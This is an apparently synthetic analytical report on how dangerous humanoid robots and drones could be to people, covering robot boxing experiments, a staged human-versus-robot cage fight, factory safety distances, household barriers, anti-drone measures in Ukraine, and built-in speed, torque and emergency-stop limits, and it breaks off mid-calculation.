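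In *RoboStriker* (August 2026), Yin, Liu and colleagues trained software to control a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulated boxing matches. The software learned from about 30 minutes of professional boxers' recorded movements, half of which mirrored the other half. It trained first against a stationary opponent, then against opponents that were also learning.

RoboStriker landed 68.5% of its punches in simulation, where any punch with a force above 10 newtons counted as a hit. Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, and less than 4% of the force that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a brief impact to the chest. The hit rate is evidence that the robot can reach a moving opponent, but it doesn't show that the robot can hurt one.

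In the experiment, a version of the software trained only against a motionless opponent lost to the full system in 95% of bouts. A robot's success against a dummy or a stationary hand is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against someone who moves.

In November, a team that included some of the same researchers published a stronger system, *X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). They report that it won 97.62% of 16,384 simulated bouts against RoboStriker, using four kinds of humanoid. This was mostly an advance in balance rather than in fighting. X-Box won 90.91% of the bouts because its opponent fell, another 6.71% because its opponent left the arena, and only one bout on points.

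RoboStriker's software has to choose tactics and keep the robot balanced at the same time. X-Box splits these jobs between two programs. One picks from 17 commands, such as a left hook or a step back, and the other carries out the movement while keeping the robot upright.

When X-Box fought an opponent with the same balance program but a different way of choosing moves, it won only 63.57% of the time. Falls decided about 7% of those bouts, and most of the rest went to the time limit. So punches rarely knock over a humanoid that balances well, at least in simulation.

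The researchers then staged 18 bouts between real robots, using the G1 and AgiBot's A3. No robot fell. With so few bouts, though, this result would still happen about one time in 20 if the true chance of a fall was 15% per bout:

0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05.

Each robot also wore an external tracker on its back and received its opponent's fist positions by transmission. A robot attacking a person couldn't expect that help.

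Even with this help, the robots often lost track of where they were, because their own moving bodies blocked the tracking system. For safety, they stood idle whenever that happened. The table compares how they spent their time while running X-Box.

| Robot | Idle in simulation | Idle in reality | Punching in simulation | Punching in reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgiBot A3 | 35.5% | 49.4% | 43.2% | 29.5% |
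| Unitree G1 | 32.5% | 51.5% | 45.0% | 21.5% |

The G1 punched less than half as much in reality as in simulation, and both robots idled for about half of each round. Some of the idling was deliberate, since it was one of the 17 commands, but the increase over simulation came mainly from lost tracking. Better sensors could fix much of the tracking problem.

The X-Box software also can't interrupt a movement once it has started, because the researchers found that allowing interruptions made training difficult. Someone who recognised the start of a hook could step out of the way and would have until the movement ended to run or push the robot.

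The robots couldn't measure the force of the blows they received, so we can't tell from the real bouts whether the punches would have hurt. The bouts are good evidence that humanoids can throw punches without falling over.

### The San Francisco cage fight

The most direct evidence involving a person comes from a show on 18 September 2026, in which the company Robot Entertainment Kombat (REK) put the internet entertainer Frankie LaPenna in a cage with three humanoids, one after another. International Business Times' *California Orders a Halt to Human-vs-Robot Cage Fights* (2026) reports that a pilot controlled the robot remotely through a virtual-reality system and that about 100 spectators watched.

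The fullest account is from the Los Angeles Times, which Slashdot's *'Human Vs. Robot' Cage Match Was Illegal, Says California* (2026) quotes at length. LaPenna, who weighs 205 pounds (93 kilograms), wore a helmet, padding and spiked gloves. He easily beat his first opponent, which the organisers called "the child robot".

The second was a humanoid styled after the Terminator and listed as 6 feet tall and 200 pounds (91 kilograms). One of its kicks knocked LaPenna across the mat. Another kick brought the robot down, and its head came off. LaPenna finished the bout standing with one foot on the robot.

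He took the robot to the ground several times early in the third bout, but then grew tired and asked to stop. He said afterwards that the robot doesn't get tired or stay down.

Barmann (2026), in *That Humanoid Fighting Robot Startup on Van Ness*, questions whether LaPenna won two out of three bouts and describes the second as nowhere near a fair fight, with LaPenna flying backwards at every kick. TechSpot's *Humanoid robots pummel YouTuber in cage matches* (2026) also focuses on the robots' successes, including a kick to the face and a series of fast punches that knocked him down. These accounts may describe different moments, because short clips of the best kicks spread more widely than the full fight.

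LaPenna was probably acting for part of the fight. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a robotics newsletter's report, describes him as "supplying theatrical reactions", and *A TikTok Influencer Fought a Robot in the Octagon* (Prada, 2026) calls it a promotional fight. REK had an obvious interest in making its robots look dangerous.

That interest is also a reason to be careful with the promoter's figure for kick force, listed on the fight video as 850 pounds, or about 3,800 newtons. Even an accurate measurement would depend on what the robot kicked, because the force in a brief impact grows with the square root of the target's stiffness. The same kick would produce twice the force on a surface four times as stiff. A reading from a hard plate would therefore greatly overstate the force on a padded stomach.

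LaPenna's reported injury was to his hand, from hitting a metal frame. A person who punches a robot can get hurt even if the robot never hits them.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times that it was unfair to put a person in with "a heavily motorized system that's only going to dominate". He noted that REK's steel robots can weigh several hundred pounds. If LaPenna really won two bouts, Goldberg's prediction is too strong for this event. But his warning about risk is sound, because a person could win most of a fight and suffer a serious injury from one kick to an unprotected head.

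The California State Athletic Commission responded by ordering REK to cease and desist from holding or promoting any boxing or mixed martial arts match "involving any human" in the state without its approval, and warned that unlicensed contests are a misdemeanour. The Los Angeles Times dates the order to 23 September, while TechSpot gives 30 September, the day REK's chief executive posted it online. REK argues that the law doesn't cover fights against robots.

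The order was about licensing, and the commission published no findings on how dangerous the robots are. According to *Media Monitor*, the order doesn't cover fights between robots.

### Strength, balance, stamina and autonomy

One staged event is weak evidence about how a real attack would go. It is more useful for some questions than for others.

On strength, the fight shows that a full-size humanoid can knock over an adult of about its own weight. That can be enough to injure someone badly, because the floor does the rest. A head with a mass of 4.4 kilograms that falls 1.6 metres gains

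4.4 × 9.8 × 1.6 ≈ 69 joules.

In the cadaver tests that Haddadin and colleagues cite, head impacts below 50 joules usually caused no fracture, while those of 50 to 100 joules caused simple fractures or worse. People normally break a fall with their arms or hips, so 69 joules is close to the worst case. A padded mat and a helmet protected LaPenna from this danger, but people don't wear helmets at home. Once someone is on the floor, the robot can also clamp them or fall on them with hundreds of joules.

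Balance was the robots' clearest weakness. A kick pushes the robot backwards as hard as it pushes the person forwards, and a humanoid must absorb that push while standing on one leg. This may be why the second robot fell after its own kick. Slashdot's editor noted that some robots in the fight seemed to fall over on their own.

A steady push can also topple a humanoid. If it stands still and doesn't lean into the push, the force needed is

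F = Wd ÷ h,

where W is its weight in newtons, d is the horizontal distance from its centre of mass to the edge of its feet on the far side, and h is the height of the push. For a 91-kilogram robot with d = 0.15 metres and h = 1.3 metres, that is

91 × 9.8 × 0.15 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 103 newtons,

about the effort of holding up a 10-kilogram bag. Most adults can push much harder than that.

In practice, a good humanoid steps back to recover its balance, so a person has to push it over faster than it can move its feet, and has to come within reach of its arms to do so. The comparison with the X-Box bouts suggests that pushing a robot over will become a weaker defence, since balance improved most between August and November.

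The robots had the advantage in stamina, but the test was unfair to LaPenna because he had already fought two opponents when he met the third, which may have been fully charged and cool. Even so, few untrained people can fight at full effort for as long as a G1 can work before it must cool down. A person is therefore probably better off using their early advantage to get away than trying to win.

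A human pilot watched LaPenna and chose the robots' attacks, so the fight is not evidence of autonomy. The robots' software still had to keep them balanced, as it does in other remote-controlled humanoids. In *Roboty okładają się pięściami i ostrzami na ringu. Ludzie tylko trzymali kontroler*, a Polish report on REK's later robot-against-robot contest in San Francisco, Łysoń (2026) compares this to a video game, where a player can press the kick button without thinking about how the character stays upright on one leg.

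None of these events tested an autonomous humanoid, using only its own sensors, against a person who fought back. X-Box chose its own attacks, but it relied on external tracking and fought only other robots. In the cage fight, REK's robots fought a person, but they relied on a human to see and make decisions for them.

A hijacker or an abusive owner doesn't need that combination, because they can steer the robot themselves. The cage fight fairly closely resembles an attack by one person using one robot, except that the victim would have no padding or warning and might not be able to call an end to the fight.

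## How well barriers, distance and other simple measures work

LaPenna fought his robots inside a cage, but a person at home can leave the room, close a door or go upstairs, none of which requires changing the robot. The table lists such measures and the ability each one takes away from the robot. "Inference" marks a conclusion that follows from how robots work but has not been tested directly.

| Measure | Ability removed | Evidence | Known weakness |
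| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fence with an interlocked gate | Movement | Long use in factories | People go inside to fix things |
| Safe distance | Movement | Measured stopping times | Only a head start if the robot doesn't stop |
| Fighting arena | Movement | Competition rules and routine use | Its doors have to open |
| Weapon lock | Physical force | Competition rules and routine use | Anyone can take it off |
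| Closed or locked door | Movement | Tests of closed doors, inference for most locked ones | Robots with hands, people with keys |
| Stairs | Movement | Tests | Legs and tracks |
| Raised position | Movement | A joke that inference partly supports | Arms and flight |
| Loose obstacles | Movement | Inference from competition bans and recorded falls | They trip people too |
| Water | Continuation | A joke and inference | Sealed robots, danger to people |
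| Nets over roads | Movement | Wide use in war, no published success rate | They protect only what is underneath |
| Solid cover | Sensing and movement | Use in war, a survivor's account | People have to come out |
| Jamming | Continuation, by cutting the radio link | Figures from war | Cables and onboard software |
| Interception | Continuation | Figures from war | Faster or more numerous drones |

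### Fences and safe distances in factories

Factories have the most experience keeping people away from dangerous robots. They usually fence the robot in and fit the gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Some gates also stay locked until the robot has stopped moving.

If a gate has no such lock, someone could walk in and reach the robot while it is still slowing down. Light curtains, rows of beams that stop a machine when a person breaks one, have the same problem. Engineers therefore have to place both far enough away for the robot to stop first. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the standard's 2024 edition:

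S = (K × T) + D + Z.

S is the minimum distance in millimetres. K is the person's approach speed in millimetres per second, which is 1,600 for walking and 2,000 for a moving arm. T is the time in seconds between the person triggering the safeguard and the robot stopping. D allows for how far someone could reach past the safeguard, and Z allows for things like measurement errors and weakening brakes.

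Suppose a light curtain and its controls take 0.1 seconds to react, the robot takes another 0.35 seconds to stop, and engineers add a margin of 0.05 seconds. T is then 0.5 seconds. If D is 850 millimetres, roughly an arm's length, and Z is 100 millimetres, the distance for someone walking towards the robot is

(1,600 × 0.5) + 850 + 100 = 1,750 millimetres.

If worn brakes raised the robot's stopping time to one second, the person could walk another 800 millimetres before it stopped. Engineers measuring this time have to use the highest of ten results.

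The formula doesn't protect everyone. The previous edition didn't account for running, jumping or falling, according to CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010*. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 2 metres in half a second and reach the robot in the example before it stopped.

Newer sensors can monitor a three-dimensional space instead of a flat curtain. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, advises using the same walking speed for these sensors. If the monitored space fits the danger area well, nobody can reach around, over or under it.

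The 2024 edition also added a calculation for machines that move around, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024*. It includes the distance the machine itself travels before it stops. If a cart moving at 2 metres per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 4 metres per second every second, it travels

(2 × 0.1) + 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.7 metres.

The cart takes 0.6 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it covers about 1 metre. It must therefore react while they are still at least 1.7 metres apart, before any allowance for reaching or errors. Brooks's three-metre rule for walking humanoids is similar but cruder.

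All these calculations assume that the robot stops. If it keeps coming, distance is only a head start. A robot running at 3 metres per second catches someone who is 10 metres ahead and walking away at 1.6 metres per second after

10 ÷ (3 − 1.6) ≈ 7 seconds.

That could be enough to get through a door and close it.

Layne's findings are some indirect evidence that fences protect workers, because most of the deaths he counted happened during maintenance, when workers often have to go inside the fence. But he couldn't compare fenced robots with unfenced ones, so his figures don't show how many deaths fences prevented.

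### Cages, locks and lost signals in robot fighting

Robot combat sports have to protect people from machines that builders design to do damage. NHRL (2025), the rulebook of the National Havoc Robot League in the United States, covers robots in classes of 3, 12 and 30 pounds (1.4, 5.4 and 13.6 kilograms). The league's safety measures remove three abilities:

- Movement: fights take place in enclosed arenas with double-layered polycarbonate walls, according to the encyclopedia article *National Havoc Robot League*. Teams can't drive a robot or run its weapon while the doors are open. Doing so earns a demerit, and three demerits mean disqualification.
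- Physical force: every weapon needs a lock that holds it still. Teams normally keep the lock on outside the arena and remove it just before the fight.
- Continuation: a robot that loses its radio signal must stop driving within 30 seconds and stop its weapons within 60. Inspectors test this before the robot can compete. Autonomous robots are welcome, but people must be able to switch them off by radio.

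Thirty seconds is very slow by factory standards. A robot moving at 3 metres per second could travel 90 metres in that time. The shutdown rule is safe enough only because the robot is already inside a cage.

The cage has to be strong. The league allows projectiles at up to 300 miles per hour, or 134 metres per second. A 100-gram object at that speed has

½ × 0.1 × 134² ≈ 900 joules

of kinetic energy, more than a falling full-size humanoid.

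SPARC's rules for the sport include an even simpler measure. Outside the arena and test areas, teams must raise or block up their robots so that the robots' wheels or legs can't move them if someone switches them on. This costs almost nothing and works even if the electronics fail.

The rules are good evidence of what experienced organisers think is necessary, but they don't show how well each measure works, because they include no injury figures for events with and without it. Everyone involved also wants the measures to work, but a hijacker would not.

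Factories and robot-fighting leagues both put the barrier around the robot instead of the people. A household could do the same by locking its robot in a storeroom overnight. One lock would protect everyone in the home while they slept, but it wouldn't prevent an attack during the day.

### Doors, stairs and high places

Tests show that a closed door only delays a capable humanoid. At the DoorMan program's average of 15.4 seconds per door, someone ten minutes from help would need

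600 ÷ 15.4 ≈ 39

closed doors in a row to keep such a robot out until it came. A closed door therefore works well for someone who is leaving and badly for someone who plans to wait behind it.

Locks should hold a robot for much longer, but this is mostly inference, because the published tests measure whether robots can operate doors, not whether they can break them down.

Furniture can help if the door opens towards the person. A robot can't push steadily with more force than its feet can grip the floor. With a grip of 0.7, a 32-kilogram Unitree G1 can push with at most

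0.7 × 32 × 9.8 ≈ 220 newtons.

Sliding a 60-kilogram wardrobe over a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 takes

0.5 × 60 × 9.8 ≈ 290 newtons.

The wardrobe should therefore hold back the G1 but not a 90-kilogram humanoid, which could push with about 620 newtons. This too is an engineering inference, and a robot that ran into the door could briefly push much harder.

Tests and contests show that stairs stop some robots but not others. Going upstairs may also leave a person with no other way out, a risk that no robot test measures.

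Munroe's advice to sit on the kitchen counter is a joke, but physics supports it for the small combat robots he had in mind. To get onto a counter 0.9 metres high, a robot would have to leave the floor at

√(2 × 9.8 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2 metres per second

straight upwards, which wheels can't make it do. The counter is no defence against a humanoid, which could simply reach up and grab the person. It wouldn't stop a flying robot either, and NHRL lets those compete.

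### Obstacles and water

The evidence that loose obstacles work against robots is indirect. NHRL, a robot combat league, bans caltrops, door stops and debris intended to strand an opponent. A wheeled robot gets stranded when its body rests on an object and its wheels lose their grip on the floor. The league also bans radio jammers, devices that tangle moving parts, and weapons that mainly block an opponent's view.

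A ban on these things is some evidence that they work, but much weaker evidence than a test. Organisers would have less reason to ban them if they didn't work, but they also want entertaining fights and an arena they can clean quickly, and a jammer could interfere with the safety controls on other robots.

Pinning a robot also keeps it from attacking, at least when another robot of similar weight does it. NHRL's *2026 Rules and Judging Criteria Q&A* explains that the league changed its scoring so that robots would stop winning mainly by pinning their opponents. A person who tried to pin a humanoid would be within reach of its arms, so it would be better to pin it with a heavy table.

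Legged robots can step over objects that would stop a wheeled robot, but they can also trip, as NASA's Valkyrie did on concrete blocks. Boxes scattered across a hallway would therefore probably slow many humanoids, but they would also slow anyone trying to leave that way, especially in the dark.

Munroe's other kitchen tip, to let the sink overflow, is a joke. Shallow water might short-circuit a robot with exposed electronics near the floor. It would not damage a well-sealed one, because equipment with the common IP67 rating can survive half an hour under a metre of water. Flooding a kitchen also puts the person in a wet room with electrical appliances. NHRL bans robots from expelling most liquids, but the rule is not evidence that water disables opponents.

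Deep water should stop most humanoids. A 90-kilogram robot sinks unless it displaces at least 90 litres of water, and few robots can swim. But the person in the water may get tired or cold long before the robot's battery runs out, and for someone who can't swim well, the water is probably more dangerous than the robot.

### Nets and solid cover against drones

In Ukraine, both armies have spent years trying to get past each other's defences against drones, but nobody has made a similar effort against these household defences.

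Nets over roads stop small drones before they reach the vehicles underneath, much as Scharre expected chicken wire to do. Ukraine protected more than 2,200 kilometres of roads near the front between April 2025 and mid-November 2026, according to UNN's *На прифронтових дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026). The work has sped up, with army engineers covering more than 1,300 kilometres in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including 266 in August, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ЗСУ з початку року захистили від дронів понад 1300 км логістичних шляхів* (2026). Mukhina's *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (2026) reports that in October Ukraine made protecting routes from drones a national priority through 2028.

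Russian forces build anti-drone nets too. In the Kherson region, which the front line divides, Ukraine had protected more than 207 kilometres of routes by June, according to UNN's *В Херсонской области оборудовали более 207 км антидроновой защиты на ключевых маршрутах* (2026). Russia's defence ministry said in August that its forces had put up 200 kilometres of nets there, according to Zvezda's *Инженеры повесили более 200 км антидроновых сетей в Херсонской области* (2026).

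Two opposing armies keep building nets, which suggests that the nets work. But neither army has published the share of drones that nets stop, and that share can't be inferred from casualty figures. UN monitors attributed 435 civilian deaths and injuries to short-range drones in March 2026 (UN Ukraine, 2026) and 677 in June (UN Ukraine, June figures). The number reached a record 821 in July (Frontliner, *The drone sees its target*, 2026) and fell to 448 in October (h.ua, *У жовтні 2026 року російські атаки забрали життя щонайменше 372 цивільних*, 2026).

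Ukraine was adding nets from March to October, but the changes in casualties over that time don't reliably show whether the nets worked, because the number of drones and the number of people outdoors may also have changed. Taken alone, March to July would suggest that nets failed, and July to October that they succeeded. The monitors linked a fall in casualties in the Kherson region to temporary circumstances, so it would be wrong to credit the nets for it.

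Nets also don't stop the weapons that cause most civilian casualties in Ukraine. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports 2,353 civilian casualties from all weapons in October. Short-range drones caused about 19% of them, so stopping every such drone would still have left about four-fifths of the casualties. Missiles and long-range drones caused 55%.

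Solid cover protects against more kinds of weapons. In ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026), Natalia Sergienko, an aid worker in Kherson, describes hearing a drone close behind her and running to a basement. This is only one account, but a drone that relies on a camera can't see through a basement wall. Kherson has also put concrete shelters on its streets.

Cover has limited use because people have to leave it for food, work and medical care. According to Frontliner, a short-range drone can appear on any ordinary route between a home and a shop.

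Moving away gives more lasting protection. Short-range drones operate within tens of kilometres of the front at most, so people who move far enough escape them, though not long-range drones. Almost 80% of Kherson's pre-war population of about 283,000 has left. Leaving is dangerous, because short-range drones can reach the start of the journey.

### Warning, interception and jamming

A warning gives people time to use another defence, but it doesn't limit what a robot can do. Warnings of small drones give people very little time. A Kherson official told ABC News that residents get no warning when these drones cross the river.

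Suppose someone hears a drone 100 metres away flying towards them at 20 metres per second. They have five seconds, enough to run about 20 metres. Shelters would have to stand no more than 40 metres apart along a street for everyone on it to reach one in time.

People have much longer to react to long-range drones. A drone that radar detects 150 kilometres away would take 50 minutes to arrive if it flew at 50 metres per second, and 25 minutes if it flew twice as fast.

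Faster drones have also made interception less effective. Ukraine uses small interceptor drones to destroy long-range ones in flight. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that these interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types by May 2026. Russian launches then declined noticeably. But Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine stopped began to fall.

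By autumn, jet-powered drones could make up most of an attack. Russia launched 108 long-range Shahed-type attack drones on the night of 13 October, and 74 of them were jet-powered, according to *Russian attacks kill at least 10, injure 74 across Ukraine* (York, 2026). Ukraine still stopped most drones in some attacks that month. In one, its air force reported neutralising 114 of 137 drones, or 83%, which left 23 (Шульга, *Українські військові знешкодили 114 зі 137 російських дронів*).

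Ukrainian forces suppressed 93% of the more than 5,600 drones Russia used in the Kherson region in the first week of June 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Херсонщину за тиждень атакували понад 5,6 тисячі російських дронів*. The figure gives some idea of how well jamming works, but it comes from one side in the war and doesn't separate jamming from other methods. Even if it is right, about 390 drones got through that week, or 56 a day.

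Jamming doesn't affect drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, and the Kherson official said these drones were becoming more common. The cable adds weight and can snag. Software that steers the last part of the flight avoids both problems.

### How long simple measures last

A hopeful view is that cheap, simple defences will keep working as robots get better. The record is mixed:

- Interceptor drones were working at scale by spring 2026 and had lost ground by July.
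- Nets were still spreading after 19 months of construction.
- Closed doors defeated some of the world's best robots in 2015, but only delayed a good humanoid in 2025.
- Fences still work in factories, where the robots aren't trying to get out.

How well a defense works depends more on what an attacker must change to defeat it than on how simple it is. Jamming relies on the drone using a radio link, and interception relies on catching the drone, so an attacker can weaken these defenses with a different link or a faster engine. A net or wall blocks anything of a certain size, however the attacker controls it, so getting past one may require a different kind of weapon.

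Each attack uses up interceptors, so their cost grows with the number of drones, while a net can stop many drones before it needs repair, so its cost depends mainly on the length of road. Covering 2,200 kilometres of road with a netting roof 8 metres wide and two sides 5 metres high would need about 40 square kilometres of net. At the army engineers' pace in August, this would take more than eight months to build.

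Because an attacker can choose where to strike, defenders have to cover every place worth striking, which favours measures that are already widespread. Most homes have doors and many towns have basements, and people can use them in seconds at no extra cost. These may not be the strongest defences, but they are the only ones most people could use in a surprise attack.

### Many robots, or one with a helper

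A defence that stops 93% of drones will usually stop a single one. If each drone's fate is independent of the others', the chance of stopping all of a group of ten is

0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48,

and for a group of 50 it is about 3%. Improving the defence to 99% would raise the chance for 50 drones to about 61%. A town that faces hundreds of drones a week therefore needs shelters even if its jamming is excellent.

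Using more robots makes less difference against a barrier that stops them all for the same reason, as stairs stop robot vacuums. But robots can sometimes combine their strength. Two G1s could together push with about 440 newtons, enough to move the wardrobe that stopped one. One robot can also hold a door open for another, or the two can approach from different sides and leave the person no exit.

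A human helper can undo many barriers even faster. In NHRL fights, a team whose robot gets stuck can ask once for staff to free it with a "house" robot that they drive. The attempt generally lasts no more than 25 seconds, so an obstacle that might have held the stuck robot until its battery died can stop it for less than half a minute.

An abusive owner can undo most barriers against a robot in their own home. The only barriers that still work are those that also keep the owner out, such as a lock the owner has no key for or a different address.

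Someone who hijacks a home robot from a distance can act physically in the home only through the robot. They may know how to remove its software limits, but they can't pick it up after it falls or lift it over a stair gate. They could still use its speaker to ask someone to open a closed door, so everyone in the home needs to know why the door is closed.

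## Limits built into the robot

A robot built to move slowly is slow in every room, whoever gives it orders, while a locked door protects only the people behind it. Built-in limits last longest in hardware, because a hijacker may be able to remove a limit that exists only in software.

### Speed, torque, reach and grip

| Limit | Ability it weakens | What the owner gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low top speed | Movement, and force in a collision | Fast work |
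| Low torque | Physical force | Heavy lifting |
| Short reach or restricted joints | Physical force beyond a small area | High shelves and awkward corners |
| Weak grip | Physical force, and movement through doors | Stiff handles, jars and many tools |

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot that kept to this limit couldn't catch someone walking away at 1.4 metres per second, but it could still reach a toddler or a person in bed.

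A collision at that speed might hurt but probably wouldn't injure a healthy adult. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives the average weight of current humanoids as 66 kilograms. By the formula behind ISO/TS 15066, a robot of that weight moving at 0.5 metres per second hits a chest with about 390 newtons. The specification allows 280 newtons, but DLR's volunteer was unhurt by roughly twice the robot's force.

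Torque is the turning force of a joint. A joint with a maximum torque of τ newton metres can push, at a distance of r metres, with at most

F = τ ÷ r.

Cutting a robot shoulder's maximum torque from 100 to 30 newton metres reduces the push at the end of a 0.6-metre arm from about 170 newtons to 50. A torque cap protects people less when the elbow is nearly straight, because the same torque then produces a harder push at the hand. A mechanical stop that keeps the elbow bent would prevent this, but it would also shorten the robot's reach.

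The difficulty is that a robot needs force to do its work. Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, can lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms), according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Its arms together must therefore be able to exert at least

22.7 × 9.8 ≈ 220 newtons,

while ISO/TS 15066 allows only 140 newtons for clamping a chest. A permanent cap low enough to make squeezing safe would stop the robot from lifting its load.

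Makers can get round this with limits that apply only when people are near. The Chinese standards limit speed this way, and they also require humanoids to reach at least 1 metre per second on flat ground. But a conditional limit works only if the robot detects the person, and it usually exists only in software.

### Giving a robot only the functions its job needs

Vermeer and colleagues would go further and leave some abilities out. They borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity. If a system can't do much harm when it works properly, it still can't when someone hijacks it. They want makers to justify every extra sensor, joint, hand and processor by the job the robot will do.

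A robot that carries laundry along one floor needs wheels and a basket, but no arms or legs. Without them, it can't open a closed door or climb ordinary stairs. Leaving an ability out protects people better than weakening it, but only if nobody makes up for the missing ability. An abusive owner could still carry the robot upstairs or put something dangerous in its basket.

The principle also conflicts with the main reason for buying a humanoid, which is that one machine can do many jobs. A household that followed the principle might need a vacuum, a laundry carrier and a fixed kitchen arm. An attacker would then have more machines to break into, though each could do less.

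### Why an emergency stop can make a humanoid fall

An emergency stop halts a machine at once, usually by cutting its power. This works for a factory arm bolted to the floor, because brakes can hold the arm in place, but a walking humanoid needs power to stay upright.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall after an emergency stop may be more dangerous than whatever made someone press the button. Its author is the chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells alternatives to simple stops, but the physics is sound. A robot 1.63 metres tall, the average in Prather and Keller's data, would reach the floor in about 1.2 seconds if it were leaning 5 degrees when its power failed and toppled like a stiff pole. A bystander would have little time to notice and step away, and a robot that was already walking would fall sooner.

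A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest, as Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. This lets the robot take a last step or kneel before the power goes off.

Agility Robotics recounts in *Built for the Real World* that it once put Digit's safety controller outside the robot, and that Digit would fall if the two lost contact. So the company moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop that also works when communication fails.

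The onboard controller is a separate computer that can overrule the main one after a software fault or a bad decision. Its design suggests that it might also stop a hijacked robot if the hijacker controlled only the main computer. But IOActive has defeated the safety features of factory arms, so this protection may not be reliable.

A controlled stop still needs a charged battery and working motors. It also takes longer than cutting the power, which is a disadvantage when the robot's hand is already closing on someone. A good system would therefore match its response to the danger. For example, it could release the robot's grip at once while the legs keep the robot upright.

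### A robot that lowers itself when people come near

Even after these changes, Agility kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers. At a trade show in 2025, its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, said that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", according to Tech Briefs (2025). She used the term to mean that a person and a robot can safely share a space without touching the same things. Collaborative safety, which is harder, would let them handle the same object at the same time.

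Agility designed Digit 5 to be cooperatively safe. Its sensors watch for people, and it can steer around them, stand still or sit down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. It isn't afraid, of course. Lowering itself reduces the energy of any fall. If a 66-kilogram robot lowers its centre of mass from 0.8 metres to 0.4, the energy gravity can give it falls from

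66 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 520 joules

to about 260. It also can't topple as far, so fewer people are within reach of a fall.

Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility has added a handheld stop control for supervisors and a system from FORT that gives the robot data from sensors beyond its own. The outside sensors could help at blind corners, where the robot's own sensors would detect a person too late for it to sit down gently.

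The public evidence for all this is still limited and comes mainly from Agility, which is about to sell shares on the stock market. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027. The company reports 65,000 hours of operation, but those robots worked behind barriers, so the hours show little about how well Digit 5 detects people. The most useful figure would be how often it fails to react to someone who is crouching, running or partly hidden.

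Wise also identified a limit that better sensors won't remove. Warehouse carts stay safe by avoiding contact, but a humanoid has to touch things to be useful. A robot that sits down whenever a person approaches can work in a warehouse, but it can't do jobs that require touching people, such as helping someone out of bed.

### The draft standard for robots that balance

The IEEE study group identified stability as the main safety problem, according to MIT Technology Review. Prather and Keller explain that most robot standards assume a machine that stays upright without active balancing. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels.

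ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026 and still had to go to a wider vote. Drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the standard should be published around mid-2028. Digit 5 will probably reach customers about a year before that.

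The draft leaves out most of the situations that worry people. It excludes:

- homes and other places that aren't industrial, including any workplace open to the public
- robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control
- flying robots
- military robots, which ISO gives as an example of non-industrial use.

The ISO draft would not have covered the museum robot that kicked a girl in Xiangyang, because members of the public were present. It does cover misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. Whether that includes hijacking will depend on the detailed requirements, which ISO's summary doesn't give.

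ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, and companies that make humanoid robots help write them. The US delegation's project leader came from Agility, and another of its leaders came from Boston Dynamics. They know better than most people how humanoids fail, but they also have an interest in requirements that their companies' robots can meet.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry published plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). Another, on ethical design, would require robots to ask before intimate physical contact and give each one an identity code that nobody can alter. The code could help investigators find out whose robot was involved in an attack, but it wouldn't prevent one. These are proposals to write standards, so they don't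 limit any robots yet.

### Soft coverings

Nearly all humanoids have hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. Prather and Keller found only two exceptions, made by 1X and Clone. A soft covering reduces the harm from a fall without the robot having to detect anyone or make a decision.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that is flexible in ordinary use but stiffens within a thousandth of a second when something hits it. To test the material alone, they dropped a 5-kilogram weight onto it from 1 metre. The weight arrived with

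5 × 9.8 × 1 = 49 joules.

| Covering | Peak force | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86,800 N | – |
| 6 mm | 25,800 N | 70% |
| 12 mm | 11,200 N | 87% |

Even the lowest of these forces looks deadly, since a forehead can fracture at 2,000 to 3,000 newtons. But the weight landed on a rigid sensor, and a human body gives way. Stopping 49 joules over a distance d takes an average force of

F = 49 ÷ d,

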